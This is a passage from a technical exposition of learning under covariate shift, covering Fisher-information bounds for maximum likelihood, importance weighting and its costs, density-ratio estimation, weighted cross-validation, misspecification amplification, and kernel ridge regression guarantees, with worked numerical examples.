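Identification is also a matter of degree. If the doses in the trial had varied slightly around 10 mg, the slope would be identifiable in principle, but it would take a great many patients to estimate it well. Fisher information measures this. It is the curvature of the expected log-loss at the true parameters, meaning how sharply the loss rises as one moves away from them. With one parameter it is the average second derivative of the loss. With d parameters it is a d × d matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the training inputs gives I_p, and averaging over the deployment inputs gives I_q. (Papers often write I_S and I_T, for source and target.)

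For a single parameter, the cost of a shift follows in three steps:

1. Near β*, the deployment loss has no slope, because β* minimises that loss too. An estimate β̂ therefore has an excess risk of about ½ × I_q × (β̂ − β*)².
2. By a classical result, the maximum likelihood estimate from n training examples has a mean squared error of about 1/(n × I_p).
3. The expected excess risk is therefore about I_q / (2n × I_p).

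The first step requires the model to be well-specified. Otherwise, the deployment loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the parameters that minimize the expected training loss, and the remaining error does not shrink as n grows.

With d parameters, the ratio I_q/I_p becomes Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹), where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With no shift, the trace is d. A shift raises it if deployment predictions depend heavily on combinations of parameters that the training data determine poorly. Suppose the blood pressure readings have a noise variance of 1, and the doses are centered on 10 mg in both settings, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg in the trial and 1 mg in use. The trace is then 101 instead of 2. If the trial doses do not vary, I_p has no inverse and the formula does not apply, because the data cannot determine both parameters.

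### Proofs for finite samples and for all methods

Shimodaira's proof in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* holds only in the limit of very large samples, and it compares unweighted fitting only with weighted versions of the same method. It does not show how well unweighted fitting does on a finite sample, or whether some other kind of method could beat it. Jiawei Ge, Shange Tang and colleagues answered both questions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

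Their upper bound applies once n passes a minimum sample size. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk of maximum likelihood is then at most

c × Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The proof assumes that the slope and curvature of the training loss at β* stay close to their expected values, that the third derivatives of the loss are bounded, and that the training loss has a single minimum. It also needs I_p to have an inverse.

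For any method, there is some true parameter within a given region for which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹)/(50n) when n is large enough. This lower bound takes p(x) and q(x) as fixed, so it applies even to methods that use the exact distribution of deployment inputs. Maximum likelihood doesn't use that information, yet its excess risk for large n is about Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹)/(2n). Together, the two theorems imply that another method could reduce the worst-case excess risk by at most a constant factor, even when the shift is large.

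This result concerns the worst case, and outside knowledge can still help in a particular case. In one of the paper's examples, the model is logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outputs, and the inputs shift by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the output. The trace still grows like d + r². Maximum likelihood is not given the fact that the direction is irrelevant, so it estimates a small spurious effect there, and the shift magnifies it. Someone who knew this fact could fix the direction's coefficient at zero and avoid the extra error.

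### A linear example with a large shift

The paper's simplest example is a linear regression with d inputs, y = β*·x plus noise with a variance of 1. In training, each input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment, the mean moves to a vector α and the variance becomes σ². Fisher information in this model is the average of xxᵀ, so I_p is the identity matrix, I_q is ααᵀ + σ²I, and

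Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) = ‖α‖² + σ²d.

With 10 inputs and σ = 1, a mean shift of length 10 raises the trace from 10 to 100 + 10 = 110. The direction of the shift accounts for 101 of the 110, and each of the other nine directions accounts for 1. In training, inputs along the shifted direction are typically within 1 or 2 of zero, so an error in the slope along that direction has little effect on predictions. In deployment they lie around 10, so the same slope error makes the prediction error about 10 times as large and the squared error about 100 times as large.

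A standard formula also gives the exact expected squared error for this model. It exceeds the noise variance by 110/(n − 11) with the shift and by 10/(n − 11) without it. Reducing this excess to 0.01 takes 11,011 examples with the shift and 1,011 without it. The shift therefore requires about eleven times as much data, which is a substantial increase but feasible in many applications.

It is surprisingly low given how far apart the two sets of inputs are. In the direction of the shift, nearly all deployment inputs lie above 7, while a training input has about a 1 in 800 billion chance of lying there, so no realistic training set would contain an example that resembles a deployment input. The importance weight q(x)/p(x) has no upper limit and is about 5 × 10²¹ at a typical deployment input. The mean of its square under p is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so the effective sample size of the weighted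 data is practically zero for any realistic n.

Unweighted fitting succeeds because linearity is a very strong assumption. The same ten slopes apply everywhere, so examples near zero are enough to estimate them. Ge, Tang and colleagues do not assume bounded importance weights, and their upper bound does not require the training and deployment inputs to overlap. The third condition for the claim about flexible models, that training data cover the deployment inputs, is therefore unnecessary for a fixed parametric family that is identifiable and contains the true relation. The condition is again necessary for nonparametric families, which assume much less about the shape of the relation.

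The minimum sample size matters as much as the rate. In the linear example, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 1,040 with the shift and 40 without, leaving out a constant and a logarithm. The exact formula holds for any n above 11, so the threshold here comes from the general proof and not from the problem. For logistic regression the minimum is d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is about 10 billion when d and r are both 10. Ge, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be far from tight, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a logistic regression of that size on any ordinary dataset.

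### Why weighting wastes data here

When the model family contains the true relation, importance-weighted and unweighted fitting both estimate that relation, so the better method is the one with less random error. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how far a spring stretches per kilogram, and each measurement has a noise variance of 1 mm². In training, 90% of the loads are 3 kg and 10% are 1 kg. In deployment, these proportions are reversed.

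The 3 kg measurements are more informative because an error of 1 mm changes the estimate per kilogram by only a third of a millimetre. Least squares, which is maximum likelihood for this model, already accounts for this. Importance weighting multiplies each 3 kg measurement by 1/9 and each 1 kg measurement by 9, so most of the weight goes to the few 1 kg measurements, which are the least informative. With 100 measurements, the excess squared error in deployment is about 0.0022 for unweighted fitting and 0.046 for weighted fitting. Weighted fitting would need about 21 times as much data to be as accurate.

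Training on 100 measurements with the deployment mix of loads would give an excess risk of 0.01, more than four times that of unweighted fitting on the mismatched mix. Covariate shift can reduce excess risk if the training inputs are more informative than the deployment inputs. People who design experiments use this fact when they measure at extreme settings.

Ge, Tang and colleagues prove in general that, for a well-specified family, the quantity that replaces the trace in their bound for weighted fitting is never smaller than the trace. That bound also requires the weights to have an upper limit.

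The same lower bound leaves little room for more elaborate corrections to do better. Lee and Ma study a "doubly robust" method, which fits a preliminary model to the training data, uses it to fill in outputs for unlabelled deployment inputs, and then corrects the model's errors using importance-weighted training examples. Because the bound for this method contains the product of the errors in the weights and the preliminary model, an error in the weights matters only in combination with an error in the preliminary model. This makes the method much safer than plain weighting when the weights are poor estimates. But for well-specified parametric families, Lee and Ma find that its excess risk again shrinks like 1/n, and that the main terms again depend on the mismatch between the two Fisher information matrices.

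### Are large models approximately well-specified?

The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true relation exactly. Ge, Tang and colleagues connect it to modern machine learning by arguing that large models are so expressive that they make the setting "approximately" well-specified. They don't test this argument. Their three worked examples are linear regression, logistic regression and phase retrieval (recovering β from noisy values of (β·x)²), all with a known form and a fixed number of parameters.

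There are two reasons to doubt that the theorem carries over. One is that enlarging the family raises the trace. Take a single input, with mean 0 in training, mean 10 in deployment and a variance of 1 in both. The formula for the trace then gives the following values for three families, each of which contains the one before:

| Model family | Trace without a shift | Trace with the shift |
|---|---|---|
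| ax | 1 | 101 |
| ax + bx² | 2 | 3,635 |
| ax + bx² + cx³ | 3 | about 186,000 |

Suppose the true relation is a straight line, so that all three families are well-specified. To reduce the excess squared error to 0.01, the first family needs about 10,000 examples and the third about 19 million. Without the shift, they would need about 100 and 300. Extra flexibility can therefore add a lot of error on inputs far from the training data even when it adds little on familiar ones. The objection of Sugiyama and colleagues, that very complex models have a huge variance, is much stronger under a large covariate shift.

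As it stands, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an over-parameterised network. Even without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters, so the bound is useful only if there are far more examples than parameters. The proof also assumes a single minimum and an invertible I_p, whereas many different settings of such a network fit the training data equally well. Ge, Tang and colleagues suggest removing these two assumptions in future work. Large networks may still do well under covariate shift, but their success would need a different explanation.

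The other reason for doubt is the word "approximately", because a model that is nearly correct on the training inputs can be much less accurate in deployment. Suppose the truth is y = x + 0.01x², with the same training and deployment inputs as in the table. In training, a straight line misses the truth by an average squared error of 0.0003, which is negligible beside a noise variance of 1. In deployment, around x = 10, the same line has an average squared error of 1.06, about 3,500 times as much, and more training data will not reduce it. Adding an x² term removes this systematic error, but with fewer than about 3,300 training examples the straight line still predicts better in deployment, because the quadratic model's random error is larger than the line's systematic error.

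The claim would be much safer if the approximation were good at every input, including those in deployment, but even that is not always enough for unweighted fitting. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) consider a family with a member that is within ε of the truth everywhere. They prove that, even with unlimited data, unweighted fitting can choose a different member whose squared error in deployment is almost C × ε², where C is the largest importance weight. If ε is 0.1 and C is 25, the squared error can be close to 0.25, although the family contains a model whose squared error is at most 0.01.

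## Models that do not contain the true relation, and correction by weighting

When a model family does not contain the true relation, every member is wrong for some inputs, and which member is best depends on which inputs are common. With more training data, unweighted fitting gets closer to the member that is best for the training inputs, but that member may be a poor choice for deployment.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

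Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the model family consists of straight lines. In training, 90% of the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% lie between 1 and 2, spread evenly within each interval. In deployment, the shares are reversed. With unlimited training data, unweighted fitting gives a line with slope 1.62. Its mean squared error is 0.063 in training and 0.260 in deployment.

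The line does worst at the upper end, where there were few training examples. At x = 2 it predicts 2.79 instead of 4. Its mean squared error is 0.039 on the lower interval and 0.285 on the upper one. The upper interval has 10% of the weight in the average error in training but 90% in deployment.

The best line for deployment has a slope of 2.38 and an error there of 0.063. Its error on the training inputs is 0.260, so neither line is better in both settings. A quadratic fits perfectly in both without weights. One remedy is therefore to enlarge the model family until it contains the true relation, as advocates of flexible models recommend. The other is to keep the family and change the weight given to each training example.

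### Why weighting aims at the right target

The importance weight of an input is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). In the example it is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 on the lower interval and 0.9/0.1 = 9 on the upper one. Weighted fitting multiplies the loss on each training example by its weight and then minimises the average. For a fixed model with loss ℓ(x, y), the expected weighted loss in training is

Σ p(x) × p(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x, y) = Σ q(x) × p(y|x) × ℓ(x, y), summed over all x and y.

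The factor p(x) cancels. Under covariate shift p(y|x) equals q(y|x), so the right-hand side is the expected deployment loss. The weighted average is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the training samples one might have drawn equals the deployment loss. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the full derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*.

The derivation assumes that the relation between input and output is the same in training and deployment, and that every deployment input can occur in training. If the relation has changed, the last step fails, and weighting estimates the loss on deployment inputs under the training relation instead of the actual deployment loss. If some deployment inputs never occur in training, p(x) is zero for those inputs and the weight is undefined.

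With unlimited data, weights of 1/9 and 9 give the line with a slope of 2.38, which is the best line for deployment. It still has an error of 0.063 that no weighting can remove, and it predicts −1.21 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. If the mix of inputs changes again, the line will have to be refitted with new weights, whereas the quadratic would not.

### What weighting costs

An unbiased average can still be far off in any one sample. Suppose each training example carries noise with the same variance s². The weighted average of n such examples has a variance of s² × mean(w²)/n, where the mean is taken under p. A plain average of m deployment examples has a variance of s²/m. The two are equal when

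m = n / mean(w²),

which is the effective sample size. In the example the mean of w² is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.1, so 1,000 training examples count as about 123. Only about 100 of the 1,000 lie in the upper interval, and they carry 90% of the total weight.

Since the mean of w is always 1, the mean of w² is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if there is no shift. By this measure, weighting therefore does some harm whenever there is a shift. The measure is rough because it treats all examples as equally noisy, but it is a quick way to spot trouble before fitting a model.

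For moderate samples, Shimodaira compromised by weakening the weights. A common method is to raise them to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives unweighted fitting and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Another is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with that limit. Kimura and Hino describe a third, the relative weight q(x)/[(1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)], which cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 1/2, the relative weights in the example are 0.2 and 1.8. Their ratio is 9 to 1, the same as for λ = 1/2, so they give the same fitted line.

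The table compares these choices for the x² example. The errors are for unlimited data. When the weights do not average 1, the effective sample size is n × mean(w)²/mean(w²).

| Weighting | Weights (lower, upper interval) | Slope | Deployment error | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1.62 | 0.260 | 1,000 |
| Half strength (λ = 1/2) | 1/3, 3 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 360 |
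| Clipped at 3 | 1/9, 3 | 2.15 | 0.073 | 176 |
| Full | 1/9, 9 | 2.38 | 0.063 | 123 |

Half-strength weights remove most of the systematic error and keep nearly three times as many effective examples as full weights. Whether they also give a lower deployment error depends on the noise and the sample size. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive the large-sample variance of a weighted linear fit for any λ, and the weights are squared in that formula. Suppose the outputs in the x² example have noise with a variance of 1. With 100 training examples, the formula implies a deployment error, beyond the noise itself, of about 0.18 at half strength and 0.20 at full strength. With 1,000 examples, full strength does better, with an error of about 0.08 compared with 0.10 at half strength.

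Since the best λ is unknown, Zhang and colleagues fit the model at several values of λ and average the fits. They choose each fit's share of the average using the labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. They prove that if the family is misspecified, the result does as well, for large samples, as the best possible average of those fits. If the family contains the truth, a suitable penalty moves nearly all of the share to the unweighted fit. The user therefore doesn't have to know which case applies, although the guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples and only for models with a fixed number of coefficients.

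### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows p(x) and q(x), only samples from them. One could estimate each density separately and divide, but dividing by a small and uncertain number magnifies the errors. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. Least-squares fitting looks for the function s(x) with the smallest mean squared distance from w(x) under p. Expanding the square gives

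½ mean_p[(s − w)²] = ½ mean_p[s²] − mean_q[s] + a constant,

because averaging s × w over the training inputs is the same as averaging s over the deployment inputs. Both remaining averages can be computed from samples without any labels. If s takes one value a on the lower interval of the example and another value b on the upper one, the expression to minimise is ½(0.9a² + 0.1b²) − (0.1a + 0.9b), and the minimum is at a = 1/9 and b = 9.

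Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. Let P(x) be the probability it assigns to x coming from deployment. If there are equally many inputs of each kind, the weight is P(x)/[1 − P(x)]. An input in the upper interval of the example comes from deployment with probability 0.9, so its weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. When P(x) is close to 1, small errors in it cause large errors in the weight. If the classifier outputs 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, the weight becomes 999 instead of 99, though this error would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy.

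Kimura and Hino also describe methods that match summary statistics. The simplest chooses weights that give the training inputs the same mean as the deployment inputs, but many different weightings do this, so matching a few statistics may not recover the true ratio. Kimura and Hino note that all these methods become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One response is to create a series of intermediate datasets between training and deployment, estimate the modest ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimates.

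*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that correction by estimated weights can be fragile even when the shift looks minor, with high variance and results that depend on the estimation method. It concludes that one should find out when correction can be avoided.

Much of the theory assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. In one example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −log x, so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. Unbounded weights do not always ruin the correction. The mean of w² here is only 2, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 500, far more than in the x² example, where no weight exceeds 9. But unbounded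 weights are hard to estimate, because standard kernel methods produce only bounded functions.

Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative weight φ(x), which cannot exceed 1/α.
2. Cut the estimate off slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back into an ordinary weight by the formula w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ).

The cut-off matters because the conversion is very sensitive when relative weights are near their upper limit. With α = 1/2, relative weights of 1.8 and 1.9 convert to ordinary weights of 9 and 19. The cut-off rises with the number of unlabelled inputs, so the bias it causes disappears as that number grows.

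Liu and colleagues prove that weighted kernel regression with these estimates learns at nearly the best possible rate, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs. The number needed depends on how smooth the relative weight is. In the least smooth case they allow, it must grow like the square of the number of labelled examples. Leaving out constants, 1,000 labelled examples would then require about a million unlabelled inputs from training and as many from deployment. With a smoother relative weight, it might be about 32,000 of each. Collecting this many inputs may be realistic for web text, but it is hardly realistic for hospital patients.

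The theorem also assumes that the model family contains the true relation. Liu and colleagues leave open the misspecified case, in which the family does not contain it and weighting can help most.

A different safeguard is to rely less on the weights. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that errors in estimated weights usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n and pass into the fitted model as bias. Their method is doubly robust, like the one that Lee and Ma study. With f for the preliminary model, it scores a simpler model g by adding up two terms:

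- the average of (f − g)² over the deployment inputs, which treats f as if it were the truth;
- the weighted average of (y − g)² − (f − g)² over the training examples, which corrects for the errors of f.

The method works if either f or the weights are right. If f is right, the expected value of the correction depends only on the noise, not on g, so wrong weights do not affect which g scores best. If the weights are right, the (f − g)² terms cancel and leave the deployment loss of g. In the x² example, a flexible f that had learned the curve would lead to the line with a slope of 2.38 even if the weights were badly wrong. But someone with such an f could use it directly for prediction, so in this case the method mainly helps those who need a simple model for other reasons.

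### Choosing a model with weighted cross-validation

Weights can also correct the choice between models. In the earlier photograph example, the model that was more accurate on training photographs was less accurate in deployment, at 67% against 73.4%. The weights are 1/4 for clear photographs and 4 for blurred ones. The first model's weighted error rate is 0.8 × 1/4 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 40% = 33%, and the second model's is 26.6%. These equal their deployment error rates, but calculating them requires no deployment labels.

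Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) introduced importance-weighted cross-validation in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. Its simplest form leaves out each training example in turn, fits the model to the rest, and multiplies the loss on the omitted example by that example's weight. They prove that the average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss for a model trained on one fewer example. The proof holds for any loss, model and fitting method, including models with no fixed number of parameters, but it assumes the weights are known.

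They tested the method on a problem much like the x² example. They fitted straight lines to a wavy curve, with training inputs around 1 and deployment inputs around 2, and used cross-validation to choose the power λ. Over 1,000 simulated samples of 150 examples, the mean deployment error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Using the deployment outputs to choose the best λ for each sample gave 0.069. The result is impressive because the shift is severe. With the two normal distributions they used, the mean of w² is about 15, so the 150 examples have an effective sample size of about ten. The errors rose only slightly when they estimated the densities from data, with 100 unlabelled deployment inputs, but the problem had a single input variable, which makes densities easy to estimate.

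Variation in the weights makes weighted cross-validation estimates more variable. With 1,000 photographs set aside, the first model's weighted error rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for a test on 1,000 labelled deployment photographs. An unbiased estimate can also be misleading when large weights are rare. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of training and half of deployment. A test set of 500 training examples has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and its weighted estimate then ignores half of the deployment inputs. A few samples with very high estimates make up for this on average, but the typical estimate is too low. This may help explain why weighted estimates consistently understated the true error in experiments cited by Kimura and Hino.

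### What a flexible but misspecified model learns

Shimodaira's results apply to models with a fixed number of parameters. Davit Gogolashvili and colleagues extended them to much more flexible families in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They studied kernel ridge regression, which builds its prediction from simple functions, one centred on each training input, and penalizes complexity. The function used, called the kernel, determines the family. A linear kernel gives straight lines, a Gaussian kernel gives a very rich set of smooth functions, and neural tangent kernels approximate wide neural networks.

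Their theorem covers any weighting v(x), correct or not. Weighting the training inputs by v changes what the fit converges to, as if the inputs had been drawn from a distribution proportional to v(x)p(x). As the sample size n grows, the fitted function converges to the member of the family closest to the truth in mean squared error under that distribution. The table above shows this for straight lines, with a different slope for each weighting. The theorem bounds the distance between the fitted function and the best member for deployment by two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, and the second is the distance between the best member for the weighting used and the best member for deployment, which does not depend on n.

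The fixed term is zero if the weights are the true importance weights, or under any weighting if the family contains the true relation. A flexible family may still not contain it. An additive model, for example, can add any smooth function of one input to any smooth function of another, but no such sum equals the product x₁x₂. Gogolashvili and colleagues list additive kernels, polynomial kernels and the tangent kernels of finite-width networks among those whose families cannot fit some functions.

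Other families, such as the Gaussian kernel's, are dense, meaning that their members can come arbitrarily close to any function with a finite mean square. The paper concludes that for such families the fit converges to the truth under any reasonable weighting, which is its strongest support for the claim about flexible models. But the theorem assumes that the family has a member closest to the truth, and a dense family has one only if it contains the truth. Otherwise there is always a closer, more complex approximation. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) analyses weighted kernel methods when the truth lies outside the family. Such a truth is usually less smooth than the family's members, which makes it harder to learn.

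A small simulation in the 2023 paper shows that a dense family can still benefit from weights. The training inputs centre on 0 and the deployment inputs on 1.5, and the model uses a Gaussian kernel. With the best penalty for each method, unweighted fitting did slightly better than weighted fitting when the true function was smooth, but weighted fitting did better when it was nearly a step. This is probably because, with limited data and a complexity penalty, the model can't fit the step closely everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. The two methods can't differ here because of their limits, since a dense family can approximate the step as closely as one likes. For finite samples, then, a dense family behaves much like a misspecified one, in line with Amodei and colleagues' warning that a finite amount of data limits which programs a learner can consider.

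Gogolashvili and colleagues also see their result as consistent with reports that over-parameterised models handle covariate shift better, since a larger model family usually contains a better approximation to the true relation. They do not test this on neural networks, where the effect of weighting can fade as training continues.

### When the family is nearly right everywhere

A larger family may contain a better approximation to the true relation, but a nearly correct family is not always nearly as good as a correct one. Even if the family contains a model with an error of at most ε at every input, the fitted model can have a squared deployment error of almost C × ε², where C is the largest importance weight. Amortila and colleagues call this "misspecification amplification".

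With unlimited data, the squared deployment error is at most C × ε². The fitted function has the lowest training error in the family, so its training error is at most ε². Its deployment error is the training average of w(x) times its squared error at x, which is at most C times its training error.

Amortila and colleagues use a family of two functions to show that the error can come this close to the limit. With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the deployment inputs all lie in the lowest 4% of that range. The output is 0 or 1 with equal probability everywhere, so the true mean is 0.5. The good function predicts 0.6 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in both settings. The bad function predicts the true mean on the upper 96% of the range and 0.99 on the lowest 4%. Its squared error is 0.49² = 0.24 in deployment but only 0.04 × 0.24 = 0.0096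 in training. Unweighted fitting chooses the bad function because its training error is lower, and more data only makes this choice more certain.

Importance weights would solve the problem. They are 25 on the lowest 4% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, and with them the good function has an error of 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the other function. But Amortila and colleagues assume that nothing is known about the deployment inputs except the limit C, so the weights are unavailable. Some other obvious remedies also fail. Mixing the two functions leads to an equal mixture, whose deployment error is still about nine times that of the good function. Minimising the largest error instead of the average fails when outputs are noisy. If y is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, this method predicts 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4, because the largest possible error is 1/2 for the first prediction and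 3/4 for the second.

Their own remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares functions in pairs. For a candidate f and a rival g, it takes only the training examples where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, and sums the squared loss of f minus that of g. It then chooses the candidate whose largest sum against any rival is smallest. With τ = 0.3, the two functions in the example are compared only on the lowest 4% of inputs, where their predictions are 0.99 and 0.6. The good function has a much lower loss there, and the bad function's small advantage on the other 96% is ignored.

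In the general case, let g be a function within ε of the truth everywhere, and let τ = 3ε. Wherever f differs from g by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the truth, so its expected loss is larger than g's at every such input, however common the input is. Wherever they differ by less, f is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those inputs does little harm. With unlimited data, the squared deployment error is then at most 17ε², whatever the value of C. A variant lowers the constant from 17 to 10 but learns more slowly from finite samples.

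This guarantee improves on the worst case of unweighted fitting only if C is well above 10. It also has demanding conditions:

- Some member of the family must be close to the truth at every input. If it is close only on average over the training inputs, no method that picks a member of the family can avoid amplification.
- The importance weights must still have an upper limit. C disappears from the systematic error, but the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to it.
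- The proof covers finite families and bounded outputs. The threshold depends on ε, although the paper gives a way to choose it from the data.
- The method does not appear to be practical to compute. The main reason is that counting only the inputs where two functions disagree makes the quantity to be minimised non-smooth and non-convex, and so hard to minimise.

The amplification result is a worst case, and the x² example is much milder. The line 2x − 0.5 is within 0.5 of the curve everywhere between 0 and 2, and the largest weight is 9, so the limit C × ε² is 2.25. The actual deployment error of the unweighted line is 0.260, about four times that of the best line. Amortila and colleagues say that research is still needed on how common and serious amplification is in practice.

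### Hidden quantities

People also use models to infer things the data do not record, and a misspecified model can mislead them about these things even when it predicts well. Suppose a shop wants to know how much its customers care about the price of a cold drink. It charges £2 on cool days, when 20% of customers buy one, and £1 on hot days, when 60% do. A model that predicts purchases from price alone fits these figures perfectly and implies that halving the price triples demand. But customers may not care about the price in this range and may buy the drink because they are hot.

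The model predicts well as long as the shop discounts the drink only on hot days. If the shop offers a discount on a cool day, the model predicts that 60% will buy, but the true figure is 20%. Importance weights cannot help, because the model already gives the right probability at both prices in the old data, and no weighting changes those probabilities. The model is wrong about why people buy, and its accuracy on past sales cannot reveal that error. Recording the temperature would help only if the shop also varied its prices on days of the same temperature.

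The same difficulty arises for AI systems meant to infer people's values from their choices. The data contain only the choices, so a system can predict them accurately while its estimate of the values is wrong. The error may appear only when the system acts on that estimate in a situation unlike those in its data.

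## How much training data must cover the deployment inputs

A larger model family is more likely to contain the true relation, but it gives up assumptions that let a model extrapolate beyond its training data. A straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 gives a definite prediction at 3. A model that assumes only that the relation is smooth needs training examples near each deployment input, so it depends much more on overlap between the training and deployment inputs.

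### Learning from nearby examples

Suppose we know only that a function changes by at most 2 per unit of x, and the training inputs fill the range from 0 to 1. Even if unlimited data reveal the function exactly on that range, its value at 1.1 could differ from its value at 1 by up to 0.2, and its value at 3 could differ by up to 4. Knowing only that the function always rises would set no such limit, because two rising functions can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount outside it, as *Engression* (2023) points out.

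Within the range of the training inputs, accuracy at an input x depends on how densely the training data cover the inputs near x. A simple way to estimate the function at x is to average the outputs of all training examples within a distance r. A larger r brings in more examples, which reduces the noise, but their true values may differ more from the value at x. With the best choice of r, the squared error is proportional to 1/(n × p(x))^(2/3), where n is the number of training examples and p(x) is the training density at x. The error depends on n and p(x) only through their product, so dividing the density by 100 has the same effect as dividing the number of examples by 100. Either change makes the squared error 100^(2/3), or about 21.5, times as large.

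### When the importance weights have an upper limit

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove a similar result for kernel ridge regression. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the family of functions that a kernel defines.) The method chooses the function f that minimises

average of (f(x) − y)² over the training examples + λ × ‖f‖².

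The norm ‖f‖ measures the complexity of f, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises it. We can write f as a sum of standard patterns, such as waves of increasing frequency, with amplitudes θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The kernel gives each pattern an eigenvalue μ_j, and ‖f‖² is the sum of θ_j²/μ_j. If μ_j = 1/j², an amplitude of 0.1 adds 0.01 to ‖f‖² in the first pattern but 1 in the tenth. The method therefore fits high-frequency waves only if the data strongly support them.

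Ma and colleagues assume that the family contains the true relation and that no importance weight exceeds B. For a true function of norm 1 and noise variance σ², their bound on the squared deployment error is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

λB + (σ²B/n) × (the number of patterns with μ_j above λB).

The first term is the systematic error that the penalty causes. It contains B because a squared error can be up to B times as large in deployment as in training. The second term is random error, and each pattern that the penalty leaves largely free adds to it. If μ_j = 1/j², the number of such patterns is about 1/√(λB), and the best λ gives an error proportional to (σ²B/n)^(2/3). As with local averaging, the shift reduces the effective number of examples from n to n/B. With B = 100, the bound for 10,000 examples is about the same as for 100 examples without a shift, and about 21.5 times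 as large as for 10,000 examples without a shift.

No method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In the example that proves this, a training input is drawn from the deployment distribution with probability 1/B and is all zeros otherwise. Every function in the family is zero at the all-zero input, so only about n/B of the n training examples are informative. Knowing both input distributions exactly would not help.

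This result is probably the best theoretical support for the claim about flexible models, because an unweighted fit is nearly optimal even when the model family is very rich. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends the result to a broader class of kernel methods.

### Why the penalty has to weaken

The result still requires adjusting λ for the shift. The best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3), so at B = 100 it is about 4.6 times smaller than without a shift. For a fixed λ, the systematic error grows in proportion to B but the random error grows only in proportion to √B, so a weaker penalty is needed to balance them.

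People usually choose λ by cross-validation on training data, which estimates the best value for no shift. Ignoring constants, the bound at B = 100 with that value is about 55 times as large as without a shift, instead of 21.5 times. This illustrates the argument by Sugiyama and colleagues that a shift can matter for choosing a model even when it does not matter for fitting one.

A common alternative to a penalty is to find the best fit among functions whose norm is at most some fixed limit. If the true function has norm 1, a limit of 1 gives the smallest such family that contains it, and without a shift this works as well as a penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that it can fail badly under covariate shift. In their example, the true relation is y = x₁ plus noise, and there are as many input variables as training examples. In deployment every input is 1 or −1, but in training x₁ is 0 in all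 but a share 1/B of the examples. The limit on the norm requires

θ₁² + 4θ₂² + 9θ₃² + … ≤ 1,

and the true relation uses up this whole budget with θ₁ = 1. Suppose B = 100. Lowering θ₁ to 0.9 raises the expected squared error in training by only 0.1²/100 = 0.0001, and it frees 19% of the budget for fitting noise with the other inputs. The fit therefore tends to settle on a θ₁ that is too small, though in deployment a θ₁ of 0.9 costs 0.01.

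The squared error in this example is at least proportional to B³/n². If B grows like n^(2/3), this error never goes to zero, while the penalised method's error shrinks like n^(−2/9). In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the norm of the penalised fit rose with B. The penalised method performs better while choosing functions more complex than the true one, and imposing a correct limit on their complexity would make it perform worse.

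### Weights without an upper limit

A single limit B on the weights can be too pessimistic, and often no limit exists. As the previous section showed, weights can be unbounded while the mean of w² stays small. If the deployment inputs are normal with variance 1 and the training inputs are normal with variance 0.9, that mean is 1.006. But without a limit on the weights, an error can be large in deployment and almost undetectable in training, and the proof for unweighted fitting no longer works.

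Ma and colleagues therefore weight each example by w(x), capped at the square root of n × mean(w²). In the normal example with n = 10,000, the cap is about 100 and affects only inputs more than 9 units from the centre. The error then follows nearly the same formula as before, with mean(w²) in place of B, so it depends on the effective sample size. A serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the weights are known.

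### The transfer exponent

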